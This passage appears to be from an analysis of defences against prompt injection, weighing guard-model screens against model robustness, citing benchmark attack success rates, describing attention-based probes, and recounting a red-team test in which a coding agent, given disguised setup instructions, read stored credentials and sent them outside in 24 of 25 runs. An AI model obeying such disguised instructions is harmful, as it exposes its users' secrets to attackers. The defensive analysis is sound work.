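The screen may also save too little computation to matter. The first version of Anthropic's classifiers added 23% to the computation needed to run the model, so a screen had a lot of room to reduce it. A guard model with 22 million parameters adds very little to the computation used by a language model thousands of times its size. A developer who can run the guard model on every prompt avoids the screen's misses, separate threshold and retraining. The screen is easier to justify when the guard model is itself a large language model.

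### How much is left to catch

A filter matters less if the model behind it resists most attacks. Anthropic reports that in a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5% to 6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. On a different benchmark, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), attacks on the newer Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time on one attempt and 2.0% within 15. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 16.5% of the time against the most robust model from another company and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

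If 0.1% of attacks succeed, the 1,000 daily attacks in the example would lead to about one success a day without a filter. The cascade would prevent it on roughly six days out of seven, but would also block at least 500 harmless prompts a day, and possibly many more. The real success rate could be even lower, because skilled testers wrote the benchmark attacks and much real traffic comes from less skilled people.

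The model's resistance also changes the trade-off between cost and misses. The cascade's 95 extra misses a day now lead to about one extra successful attack every ten days. For each extra success, the cascade saves about ten million guard-model calls, or 1,000 dollars at a hundredth of a cent each, compared with one dollar per missed attack. That saving is a good reason to use a screen for an assistant that can do little damage, but a single leak from an agent with access to a company's files could easily cost more.

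A model's resistance to attack varies with what the model can do. WorkOS's *AI agent governance* (2026), a blog post from a software vendor, cites Anthropic's published tests of Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts. When the same model operated a graphical interface, the success rate was 17.8% for a single attempt and reached 78.6% by the 200th. At the 17.8% rate, the cascade's extra misses would let 17 more attacks succeed each day, and the cascade would save less than six dollars for each one.

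A screen could also help identify people who attack a model repeatedly. Someone who needs 100 tries to defeat a model will set off a screen with 90% recall about 90 times, unless they reword their attempts to avoid it. An application that counts flags per account could suspend that person long before the hundredth try, without relying on any single verdict. This doesn't work against indirect prompt injection, because the attacker has no account to suspend.

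When a model would have ignored an injection, blocking the document that contains it does more harm than good. Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, therefore trained two probes on the guarded model's attention, one to detect an injection and one to predict whether the model will obey it. For each attention head (one of the components that compute the model's attention), they computed

attention ratio = attention to the developer's instructions / (attention to the instructions + attention to the data)

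The system rejects a prompt only if both probes are positive. In tests on six open models, it kept detection nearly perfect and rejected far fewer documents whose injections would have failed. A word-count screen can't distinguish injections that would fail from those that would succeed, because its features describe the text and not the model's reaction to it.

The attacks that still succeed may be the hardest for a screen to recognise. In February 2026, a tester at Anthropic persuaded an employee to paste a prompt into the company's coding agent. The prompt looked like routine setup instructions, but one step was to read stored credentials and send them to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic concluded that a classifier had nothing unusual to detect because the instructions came from the user. It also concluded that only limits on which files the agent could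 read and where it could send data would have stopped the theft.
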